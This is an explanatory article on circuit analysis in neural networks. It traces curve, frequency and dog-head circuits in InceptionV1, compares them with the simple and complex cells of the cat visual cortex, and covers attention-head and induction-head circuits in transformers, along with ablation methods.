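# Circuits in artificial neural networks and the comparison with circuits in the brain

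## What is a circuit in a brain, and what is one in an artificial network?

An artificial neural network is a program that computes using many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does its task well. People design this procedure, but nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to recognise a dog or complete a sentence. Researchers use circuit analysis to try to recover that method. They look inside the network for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, and for the weighted connections through which features affect one another. A circuit is a set of features and connections that carries out some computation.

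The programme began with *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, who took neuroscience and cell biology as their models. Much of its vocabulary and several of its experiments come from the study of vision in animals. This borrowing does not establish how similar artificial networks are to brains.

### Simple and complex cells

Neurons in the brain are cells that send brief electrical pulses to one another across junctions called synapses. A pulse makes the receiving cell more likely to fire if the synapse is excitatory and less likely if it is inhibitory. Neuroscientists use "neural circuit" to mean a set of connected neurons that together carry out a computation. The classic example comes from the visual cortex of the cat.

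Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from single cells in forty anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of white light on a screen. They mapped each cell's receptive field, the region of the retina (or of the visual field) where light can influence the cell's firing. They classed 233 of their 303 cortical cells as simple. A simple cell's receptive field has adjacent excitatory and inhibitory areas, for instance a long narrow strip where light raises the firing rate, with a flank on either side where light suppresses it. Effects within an area add up, and the two types of area oppose each other, so light spread evenly over the whole field produces little or no response. The best stationary stimulus for a cell with this layout is a slit of light that just covers the strip. Turning the slit by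 more than 5 to 10 degrees usually cut the response greatly or abolished it. Neuroscientists call a plot of a cell's response against a single property of the stimulus, such as orientation, a tuning curve. For this cell, the orientation tuning curve would have a narrow peak.

The remaining 70 cells were complex. They also preferred lines at a particular orientation, but nobody could predict their responses from a map made with small spots of light. One did not respond to round spots of any size but did respond to a horizontal slit, and the slit's exact position within a field three degrees across was not critical.

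Hubel and Wiesel proposed a two-stage wiring scheme to explain both types of cell. Signals from the eye reach the cortex through a relay station, the lateral geniculate body, whose cells have round receptive fields. In the proposed first stage, several geniculate cells with fields lying in a row all excite the same cortical cell, which therefore has an elongated field and behaves as a simple cell. In the second stage, several simple cells with the same preferred orientation but slightly staggered positions excite one further cell, a complex cell. An edge at the right orientation sets off at least one of the simple cells wherever it falls, so the complex cell responds to the edge's orientation and hardly at all to its position.

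Hubel and Wiesel inferred this wiring from the cells' responses, without direct evidence of the connections, and warned that their proposals were "obviously tentative and should not be interpreted literally". Thirty-six years later, Alonso and Martinez (1998), in *Functional connectivity between simple cells and complex cells in cat striate cortex*, wrote that physiological evidence for the scheme had "remained elusive" before their own recordings. Evidence since then has mostly supported the scheme. According to the review *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry* (2024), simultaneous recordings from the two cell types in cats show pools of simple cells driving complex cells directly, and no direct excitation the other way. However, complex cells can behave more like simple ones when the contrast of the image is low. *Synaptic Basis for Contrast-Dependent Shifts in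 Functional Identity in Mouse V1* (2019), based on recordings from inside mouse cells, attributes this change to activity circulating among cortical neurons, which a purely feedforward diagram omits.

### Artificial neurons, layers and convolutions

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In the networks where circuit analysis began, that function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which replaces any negative number with zero:

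output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A neuron might have three inputs, the brightnesses of three neighbouring patches of an image, with weights of −0.5, 1 and −0.5 and a bias of zero. A bright stripe on the middle patch gives brightnesses of, say, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The sum is −0.05 + 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.8, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. If all three patches have a brightness of 0.9, the sum is −0.45 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0. If the stripe is on the left patch instead, the sum is −0.45 + 0.1 − 0.05 = −0.4, which the ReLU turns into zero.

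This toy neuron resembles a simple cell, with an excitatory strip and two inhibitory flanks. The resemblance has some support in physiology. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* (2021) recounts that adding up light linearly over a simple cell's excitatory and inhibitory regions predicts how the cell will respond to new stimuli. Complex cells do not add up light in this way, and a single weighted sum cannot imitate one, but a network with a second stage can. If several of these toy neurons have staggered positions and feed their outputs with positive weights into one more neuron, that neuron will respond to a stripe anywhere in the area they cover.

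An artificial network has layers of neurons. The outputs of one layer's neurons, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer. Training repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors.

Image networks usually reduce the number of weights through convolution, which applies copies of the same neuron, with identical weights, at every position in the image. The connection from one earlier neuron to one later neuron is then a small grid of numbers, five by five in the example that Olah and colleagues discuss. A positive number in the grid means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires at that position, and a negative number means that it inhibits it.

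Because the copies are identical, a researcher needs to study only one of each. InceptionV1, the image classifier at the centre of the early circuits work, has around 10,000 unique neurons, according to Distill, the online journal that published that work. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) counts only about 1,000 of them as early vision, against some 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. Much of that gap arises because the brain has no such sharing, so its total includes separate cells for each part of the visual field. The essay estimates that sharing often cuts the number of unique neurons in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. At that rate, the 1,000 neurons a researcher would need to study stand for ten million.

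### Transformers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and their parts look less like anything in the cat. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. That list is the start of the residual stream, a running sum at each position in the text. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself. The recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes the sum out. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after L layers is

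h_L = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

where h₀ is the embedding and each bracket holds what the two parts of one layer added. A last step, the unembedding, converts the final sum into a score for every possible next token.

The Attn terms come from attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer. A head moves information from some positions in the text to others. At each position it computes two short lists of numbers, a query and a key. How well a position's query matches the keys at that position and earlier ones determines how strongly the head draws on each of them. A separate set of weights determines what information the head copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that the computations of where to read and what to move are cleanly separable, so researchers can study each by itself.

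The MLP terms come from multilayer perceptrons, which process each position separately. They are made of artificial neurons like the one in the example above, though newer models often use a smoother function than the ReLU. A transformer with no layers could still learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", because that prediction requires only the current token. Predictions that depend on earlier tokens require attention heads.

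Two distant layers of a transformer have no weights directly between them, since they communicate through the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues multiply the weights the earlier layer uses to write to the stream by those the later layer uses to read from it. The product, which they call virtual weights, measures how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer reads. A circuit in a transformer can therefore join components many layers apart.

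The definition of a circuit in an artificial network has widened. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a circuit's nodes as neurons, or combinations of neurons within a layer, and its edges as the weights between adjacent layers. Barez and colleagues also admit whole attention heads and whole MLP layers as nodes, and count any flow of information between nodes as an edge. Hubel and Wiesel's scheme of cells connected by synapses is much closer to the narrower definition.

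### Three claims and their model in cell theory

Olah and colleagues built their essay around a comparison with Theodor Schwann, who in 1839 set out an early form of cell theory in three claims. Schwann held that the cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organisation in living things. He held that a cell exists both as a distinct entity and as a building block of the organism. And he held that cells form out of unstructured material, much as crystals do. Biology kept the first two ideas, while the one about crystals turned out, in the words of *Zoom In*, "horribly wrong". Olah and colleagues chose the precedent deliberately. They saw value in stating a strong claim plainly even where it might fail, and offered three of their own as speculation:

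1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, that is, to weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, of which a single neuron is the simplest case.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can study these rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This is the claim of universality.

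Olah and colleagues spoke of directions rather than single neurons because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. For features and circuits, they gave worked examples, such as neurons that detect curves. They also proposed testing an account of a circuit by checking whether someone who relies on it can predict what happens when the circuit's weights change. They described their evidence for universality as only anecdotal.

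"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called the study of circuits a "cellular biology of deep learning", and used the comparison to explain why universality mattered. Universality is the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and circuits. If the cells of every species had entirely different organelles and proteins, biologists might give up on cells in general and study those of a few important species. If universality failed, researchers would have to pick a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. The paper held that circuit research could still continue, but that it would be much narrower. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features.

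The field's usual name, mechanistic interpretability, came from the same series of articles. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace it to Chris Olah, who wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods. Those methods highlight the pixels that mattered most to a network's output, and they had met with growing scepticism. Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition, which compares the work to turning compiled software back into readable source code. The name therefore comes more from software and the idea of a causal mechanism than from the brain. Its meaning has also grown vague. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that some people use it only for research into causal mechanisms, others for any study of a model's internals, others for the work of one particular community, and others for all interpretability research.

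### What the comparison with the brain can mean

In 2026 Olah gave a keynote at Cosyne, a large conference on computational and systems neuroscience. One attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), summarizes part of his appeal for neuroscientists' help as the observation that brains and language models both have neurons. The attendee agreed that some of the same tools suit both, but held that artificial networks differ from the brain in fundamental ways. These views are compatible because "circuits in networks are like circuits in brains" can mean at least three things.

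Some of the same experiments work on both brains and artificial networks. Olah and colleagues borrowed tuning curves and the practice of probing neurons with synthetic images from visual neuroscience. Many experiments are far easier on artificial networks. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that a researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of images without noise, read every weight, silence any neuron, and return years later to the identical network. But being able to run an experiment does not make its result informative. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard analyses find what they are meant to find, and proposes testing those analyses on artificial networks. The relevant evidence is how well a method has performed on networks whose workings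 researchers already know.

It can also mean that the parts correspond: artificial neuron to neuron, weight to synapse, layer to stage of processing. Successful experiments would not establish this, since silencing a part and watching what breaks is a sensible way to study almost any machine. The claim needs a part-by-part comparison, and it looks more plausible for some networks than for others. The toy neuron above resembles a simple cell, but a transformer is harder to match to a brain. An attention head computes how strongly it links two positions afresh for each text, so the strength of that link is not a stored weight. The individual numbers in the residual stream don't behave like neurons either. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the model's behaviour.

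Or it can mean that both kinds of network arrive at the same solutions, for instance, that both build curve detectors out of line detectors. Matching parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. This claim extends universality to brains, and it requires the most evidence. Two neurons whose responses rise and fall together may still detect different things, such as fur and dogs. Olah and colleagues therefore wanted to see the same features across several layers of several models, joined by the same pattern of weights. For brains, they described a bolder test, in which researchers find a previously unknown feature in an artificial network and then look for it in an animal.

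## How were circuits read from the weights of a vision network?

InceptionV1 assigns each photograph to one of a thousand categories, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. Training corrected only its final answers, so no one specified what the neurons in between should detect. In 2020 and 2021, Olah, Cammarata and their collaborators published the first detailed attempt to read circuits from this network's weights.

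The weights in a network's first layer are easy to picture because they connect directly to the colours of the image. In deeper layers, a weight connects one neuron to another, and a researcher can interpret it only after learning what both neurons detect. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, liken this to working out what each stored value in a compiled program stands for. The work on InceptionV1 therefore studied the neurons first, then the weights between them. The most important layers here are, in order, conv2d2, mixed3a, mixed3b and the mixed4 layers.

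### Ten neurons that respond to curves

Layer mixed3b contains ten neurons that appear to detect curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons are curve detectors. Three use methods from visual neuroscience: collecting the natural images that excite a neuron, testing it with artificial images, and plotting tuning curves. A fourth uses feature visualisation, which relies on the network's gradients, and the last three are based on the weights. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined the first four in detail, often using a single neuron, 3b:379.

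Feature visualisation starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the chosen neuron fire more. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the neuron's activation, so the method gives causal evidence. The method produced curves every time for the ten neurons, even when Cammarata and colleagues added a term that rewarded varied images.

Natural images show how a neuron behaves in ordinary use. Neuron 3b:379 responded most strongly to photographs with clear curves at its preferred orientation, and more weakly to curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Many of the top images were clocks, so the neuron might have been detecting clocks. To find which parts of the images drove the response, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each input to the neuron by its weight. They found that the curves were responsible.

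Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. His labels matched the neuron's strong responses well, but strong responses are very rare, and 3b:379 does not activate in 89 per cent of cases. Most of the images he labelled as curves produced a weak response or none. When the researchers weighted each image by how strongly it activated the neuron, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total. They put the rest down to noisy images and to faint curves that the labeller had missed, and their attribution pictures revealed such curves in many of the images. On its own, 55 per cent would still be a modest figure.

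Drawings allow a cleaner test because the experimenter sets the curve's orientation and radius. Some simple drawn curves drove the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. These results count against the view, common among sceptics at the time, that image networks detect little besides texture. Sharp corners activated the neurons less, but the activation rose as Cammarata and colleagues rounded the corners. One weakness was that barely visible changes to a curve sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations.

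To measure the tuning curves, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one of the neurons. As a photograph turned away from the neuron's preferred angle in either direction, the neuron's response weakened and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. Together, the ten neurons cover most of the circle. Other neurons, which respond to curves at two different orientations, help fill the gaps.

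The three arguments based on the weights concern how the network builds the curve detectors, what later layers use them for, and whether a person who understands them can write a working replacement. Olah and colleagues found that the later neurons that use the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect.

### How the weights build a curve

The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from lines and from simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. The mixed3a detectors also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, a flaw that Cammarata and colleagues call an echo, but the mixed3b detectors do not.

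Each connection between an early and a later detector is a five-by-five grid of weights. When the two neurons respond most strongly to similar orientations, Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights along the shape of the curve, with zero or slightly negative weights around them. These weights in effect make the later neuron respond to small curves that run in the same direction as the larger curve at each point (tangents). When the two neurons respond most strongly to opposite orientations, the weights along the same path are negative.

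A smaller grid with made-up numbers shows what this arrangement achieves. Suppose the later neuron detects arches, curves like the top of a circle. It receives input from an early arch detector and an early bowl detector, which prefers the same curve upside down:

```
from the arch detector      from the bowl detector

   0    1    0                 0   -1    0
   1    0    1                -1    0   -1
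   0    0    0                 0    0    0
```

An arch passes through the three cells with non-zero weights. In each, the arch detector might fire at 0.8 and the bowl detector, because of its echo, at 0.2. The later neuron's sum is 3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.8, so it fires. A bowl passes through the left and right cells of the middle row and the central cell of the bottom row, whose weights are zero. The bowl detector now fires at 0.8 and the arch detector at 0.2, so the sum is 2 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −1.2, which the ReLU turns into zero. Without the negative weights, the echo alone would have produced an output of 0.4. A straight line that excites both early detectors equally adds nothing, because the positive and negative weights cancel.

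The curve detectors also respond slightly to short lines that stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned this preference from wheel spokes and clock markings, or that it is a side effect of a convenient way to wire a line detector, but they don't favour any one explanation.

### Writing the circuit by hand

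Because it is easy to invent a plausible explanation for a set of weights, the study's most demanding test was to discard the trained weights and write new ones from the explanation alone. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in a set of curve detectors. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the work in his *Alignment Newsletter*, reports that this network had about 50,000 parameters and that its author set them without looking at the original.

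The network detects curves in stages. The first stage consists of Gabor filters, small patches of parallel light and dark stripes that resemble the receptive fields of simple cells. Later stages combine these into detectors for rough lines, then for clean lines and early curves, and finally for full curves. At every stage, the positive weights follow the tangent of the shape that the next stage detects.

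Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared the handmade detectors with the trained ones on drawn curves. The handmade neurons responded much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations, but according to Shah they coped less well with colour and texture. The written account therefore explains how InceptionV1 recognises the shape of a curve, but omits at least part of what lets it do so in a cluttered photograph. The missing part may be in the many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues said they did not understand.

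### Detectors that nobody expected

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to high spatial frequency on one side and low spatial frequency on the other. Fur and woven cloth have a high spatial frequency because they vary over short distances, while a blurred background has a low one. These detectors are harder to dismiss than curve detectors, which a sceptic could suspect researchers found because they were looking for them. Many people would have guessed that an image network contains curve detectors, and neuroscientists had already found similar cells in animals.

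A typical image that excites one of these detectors shows a hummingbird's head feathers against an out-of-focus background. A detector can also respond to a frequency change that is not at the edge of an object, such as the text of a watermark. To measure what the neurons respond to, the researchers made artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. They rotated the images and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each of the fifteen neurons responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full circle. Similar neurons appear in other vision models and possibly in mice.

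The weights show that the network builds high-low frequency detectors by arranging plain texture detectors, which have no preferred direction, in space. It could instead have combined earlier neurons that already respond to a change of texture in a particular direction. For one of the fifteen, called mixed3a 110, most of the strong connections from conv2d2 either excite on the left and inhibit on the right or do the reverse. These two patterns divide the earlier neurons into one group for fine textures and one for coarse, and the same two groups feed all the other high-low frequency detectors.

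To confirm the grouping, the researchers factorised the weights, which means approximating a large table of numbers by a few simpler ones multiplied together. If k is a detector, p a position in its grid and c an earlier neuron, then

weight(k, p, c) ≈ A_k(p) × H(c) + B_k(p) × L(c)

H and L each contain one non-negative number per earlier neuron, and all the detectors share them. Each detector also has its own grids, A_k and B_k, whose numbers can be positive or negative. For a detector that prefers fine texture on the left, A_k is positive on the left and negative on the right, and B_k is close to the mirror image of A_k. The factorisation uses no information about what the earlier neurons detect. Even so, when the researchers tested the neurons in H together, weighted by their values in H, the combination responded to high frequencies and mostly ignored orientation. The combination in L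 responded to low frequencies.

At least one earlier neuron, conv2d2 181, already detects contrasts of texture with a spatial layout of its own, which the two factors do not capture. InceptionV1 also connects these layers through a narrow intermediate layer, which may make the factors unusually clean, although the researchers found similar factors in models without this bottleneck.

In the next layer, mixed3b, the high-low frequency detectors mainly help to find the boundaries of objects. Of the twenty mixed3b neurons with the strongest connections to them, eight detect boundaries of some kind. One of these, mixed3b 345, responds to vertical boundaries. It combines edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines with changes in frequency, and it responds regardless of which side has the finer texture.

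This indifference can mislead anyone reading weights across several layers. Researchers often multiply the weights of successive layers together and ignore the nonlinear steps in between, a shortcut that Voss and colleagues call expanded weights. Let x and y be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right. In simplified form, two opposite detectors compute max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x), and a boundary detector that adds them gets the size of the difference between x and y. Without the ReLUs, the sum is (x − y) + (y − x), which is always zero. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in mixed3b 345, where the expanded weights make it seem that fine texture two layers back has no effect.

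### Dogs that face left, and cars among the dogs

Deeper in the network, neurons respond to whole objects. One circuit that Olah and colleagues traced recognises dog heads over four layers. The first three contain two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and neurons in each pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other. In the last layer, some neurons take excitatory input from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way.

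The grids of weights are as specific as those of the curve detectors. Neurons that detect a head joined to a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. The final neurons respond to left-facing and right-facing heads in slightly different places, so that the snouts fall at the same point. Olah and colleagues were surprised by this, because training could have produced a much cruder detector, such as one that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

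An experiment supports this reading too. Olah reports that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. Researchers call removing a component's contribution an ablation, and neuroscientists make the same kind of inference from lesions in the brain. The result confirms that this detector matters for right-facing animals, but it does not test the whole diagram. Olah and colleagues note that eyes, snouts and fur also influence the later head detectors without going through the two pathways.

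In the car circuit, a neuron in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part. The next layer spreads this signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than passing it to another car neuron. Those neurons are therefore polysemantic, even though the network had a clean car detector one layer earlier. Olah and colleagues called this arrangement superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place. It also makes weights much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

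### Motifs

Biologists had already faced having too many circuits to study one at a time. In the early 2000s, Uri Alon and colleagues mapped which genes regulate which others in the bacterium *E. coli*. They counted the small patterns of connections in this map and in randomly rewired versions of it. Some patterns were far more common in the real map, and Alon's group called them network motifs.

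The best-known pattern is the feed-forward loop, in which gene X activates gene Y, and X and Y together activate gene Z. If Z needs both, the loop filters out short disturbances. A brief signal that switches on X does not activate Z, because Y's protein needs time to build up. A lasting signal activates Z after a delay, and Z shuts off promptly once the signal ends. A biologist who has worked this out once can look for the same behaviour wherever the pattern occurs.

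Cammarata brought the idea to the study of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues named superposition as one motif. They called another "unioning over cases", as in the network's treatment of dog heads, where it detects several cases separately and then merges them. Hubel and Wiesel's proposed wiring for complex cells is similar, since it merges simple cells with staggered positions.

A third motif, equivariance, saves researchers the most work. A family of neurons is equivariant if its members are copies of one another, transformed in some regular way. The curve detectors, for example, are copies at different rotations, and their weights rotate with them. Convolution repeats each neuron at every position in the image, but nothing in InceptionV1's design creates rotated copies, so training must have produced them. Once researchers understand one curve detector, they can work out the others by rotating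 it. Shah estimates that equivariance reduces the amount to explain in the curve circuit by a factor of about 50.

The evidence for these motifs is weaker than for Alon's. A gene typically has few regulators, so the presence of a connection is informative, and researchers can count how often a pattern occurs and compare that with chance. In InceptionV1, a neuron may be connected to nearly every neuron in the layer before it. Olah and colleagues therefore looked for patterns in the sizes and signs of the weights, which they recognised by eye. Olah listed how to find motifs systematically in artificial networks as an open question.

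In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, re-examined the curve family with a new method that looks for groups of directions in a layer's activations instead of single directions. In InceptionV1, they found one continuous, low-dimensional surface that represents curves, and the known curve detectors all read from it. On this account, the ten neurons sample a single underlying feature at different points. Fel and colleagues compare this to the old idea in visual neuroscience that a coordinated group of neurons carries a visual feature. The circuit between the early and later curve detectors still works as described, but the single neuron now seems a less natural unit for describing it.

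### Chosen examples, small weights and misleading pictures

Curve and dog-head detectors may be unusually clear examples, so it matters how many of the network's other neurons the researchers understood. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020) covers the first five layers and groups their neurons by what they detect. Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with some 80 per cent coverage in early vision. By that estimate, most neurons in the later layers were not yet well understood. Counting a neuron as understood also did not mean that it had gone through all seven tests. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors but spent months.

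A harder problem is that the researchers, with thousands of connections to choose from, generally looked at the largest and neglected the small weights. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much the many small weights contribute, and they suspect that polysemantic neurons may hide something important there. The handmade curve circuit shows that the main connections are enough to produce the main behaviour on drawn curves, but it does not show that the other connections have no effect.

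A less subjective approach is to let a procedure choose which weights to keep. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes removing weights from a network while preserving one neuron's responses to a chosen set of images. For a neuron that responds to arcs, the remaining weights changed with the arc's rotation but not with its size. This agrees with researchers' earlier conclusion, reached by eye, that curve detectors for each orientation have their own wiring and that each detector responds to curves with a wide range of radii.

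Feature visualisation has attracted the sharpest criticism, which matters because the researchers used these pictures to label neurons throughout their circuit diagrams. Cammarata and colleagues themselves warned that an image designed to excite a neuron as much as possible may be a poor guide to its weaker responses. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that a neuron's visualisation showed an unrelated picture of their choosing, while the network's behaviour on natural images stayed almost the same. Someone could use this trick to disguise what a model does.

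Geirhos and colleagues also studied networks that, like InceptionV1, had not been tampered with. They found that, through much of a network, visualisations produced quite different activations from natural images of what they were supposed to depict. A visualisation can therefore activate a neuron through a path in the network that photographs seldom activate. This does little to weaken the case for the curve detectors, because photographs, drawings and the handmade circuit all support the same conclusion. The labels of many other neurons are less secure because they rest mainly on a visualisation and a handful of top-scoring photographs, both of which sample only a neuron's strongest responses.

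## How are circuits found among the attention heads of a language model?

An attention head computes its links afresh for each text, so researchers cannot read them from stored weights as they did in InceptionV1. In very small transformers, they have instead multiplied weights together and used the result to predict what each head would link and copy. In larger ones, they alter the activity of individual heads while the model processes a sentence and measure how its prediction changes.

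### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues rewrote the arithmetic of an attention head so that its two jobs come apart. If xᵢ is the residual stream at position i, then

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

output(i) = A(i, 1) W_OV x₁ + A(i, 2) W_OV x₂ + … + A(i, i) W_OV xᵢ

The first line compares the query at position i with the key at position j to give a score. A step called softmax turns the scores for position i into attention weights, A(i, j), which are positive and add up to 1. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. W_QK, which combines the query and key weights, therefore determines which positions the head attends to. W_OV combines the weights the head uses to read from the stream with those it uses to write back, so it determines what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues call the two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

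In a transformer with one layer of attention heads and no MLPs, the heads' only input is the token embeddings. Multiplying a head's two matrices by the embedding and unembedding weights then gives two tables, each with a row and a column for every token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, and a researcher can look up the largest ones.

Some of these entries explain odd mistakes. Suppose a head's QK table links both "in" and "at" back to an earlier "keep", and its OV table raises the scores of "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep". The head then helps complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But neither table contains all three words, so the head must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in trained models. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads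 in a one-layer model largely copied tokens from earlier in the text to places where those tokens seemed plausible.

### Two heads that continue a repeated pattern

In a model with two layers, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first to compute its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. In the two-layer model they analyzed, only K-composition was significant, and it linked a single first-layer head to several second-layer heads. These second-layer heads continue patterns that have already occurred in the text, and Elhage and colleagues named them induction heads.

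Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later. The first-layer head is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one before it. At B's position, it records in the residual stream that the preceding token was A. At the second A, the induction head computes a query that represents A. This query matches the key at B's position because the induction head computes its keys from the first head's record and hardly at all from B itself. The induction head therefore attends to B, and its OV circuit raises B's score as the next token.

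A one-layer model cannot do this, because B's position would hold no information about A. It can only learn that certain tokens tend to follow others. The induction rule works for any A and B. Elhage and colleagues tested this on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are useless, and the induction heads still attended to the correct positions. The weights were also consistent with this account. In every induction head, the matching part of the QK circuit and the copying part of the OV circuit had mostly positive eigenvalues, roughly as expected of a matrix that maps tokens to themselves.

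In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used the random-token test to define an induction head as any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's score. This definition covers more than one mechanism. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, they saw evidence of heads that find the current token's earlier occurrence by its position number and then shift that number forward by one.

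### Evidence from training and from ablation

Language models usually predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, because they have more context to draw on. Olsson and colleagues call this improvement in-context learning and propose that induction heads cause most of it. They measure the improvement by comparing the model's loss, the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability, at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text.

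"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and compared their loss on the 50th token of a text with their loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the gap between the two losses jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. (A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the 50th.) Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change.

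The predictions changed as induction heads would change them. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at predicting phrases that had occurred before and worse at predicting words that broke an earlier pattern. For example, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before the first "Mrs Potter", so "Potter" became harder to predict.

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because they have a common cause. Perhaps models learn at this point in training to combine heads from different layers in general, and induction heads are only one of the results. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one, which lets even a one-layer model do induction. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in deeper ones. They also removed induction heads from trained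 models. In small models without MLPs, this ablation eliminated almost all in-context learning. They considered the ablations only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and they did not have ablations for their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

Researchers have since run ablations on larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance once their induction heads were removed, while removing the same number of other heads did little harm. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B, after recalling one item from a list, would recall the next item. The probability that it did fell from 0.98 to 0.28 with 50 induction heads removed, but only to 0.90 with 50 random heads removed.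 Both tasks depend on repeated sequences, so induction heads would be expected to matter more in them than in tasks without repetition.

The wider claim about induction heads has less support. In few-shot learning, a prompt contains several worked examples of a task and the model must do the next one. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that few-shot learning depends mainly on "function vector" heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. These heads overlap little with induction heads. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained without any reward for predicting tokens that induction heads could have predicted. The models still developed few-shot abilities, but without the usual sudden transition.

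The disagreement is partly about how to measure in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it by the fall in loss over a text and said that this differs from few-shot learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares both measures in models that add layers during training or reuse the same layers several times. In these models, induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting later tokens, and function vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks. Induction heads are well established as a mechanism for continuing repeated text, but they no longer look like the main explanation for everything a model learns from its prompt.

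### From ablation to patching

A researcher who removes a head must choose what replaces its output in the sum that forms the residual stream. Zero ablation uses zero, which may be an unusual value because later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Mean ablation uses the head's average activation over a set of reference texts, which keeps whatever is the same in all of them and removes what varies. The average may also be a value that the head never produces, so resampling ablation uses the head's activation on another text, picked at random. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that the choice of ablation method can change which circuit a researcher finds for the same model and task.

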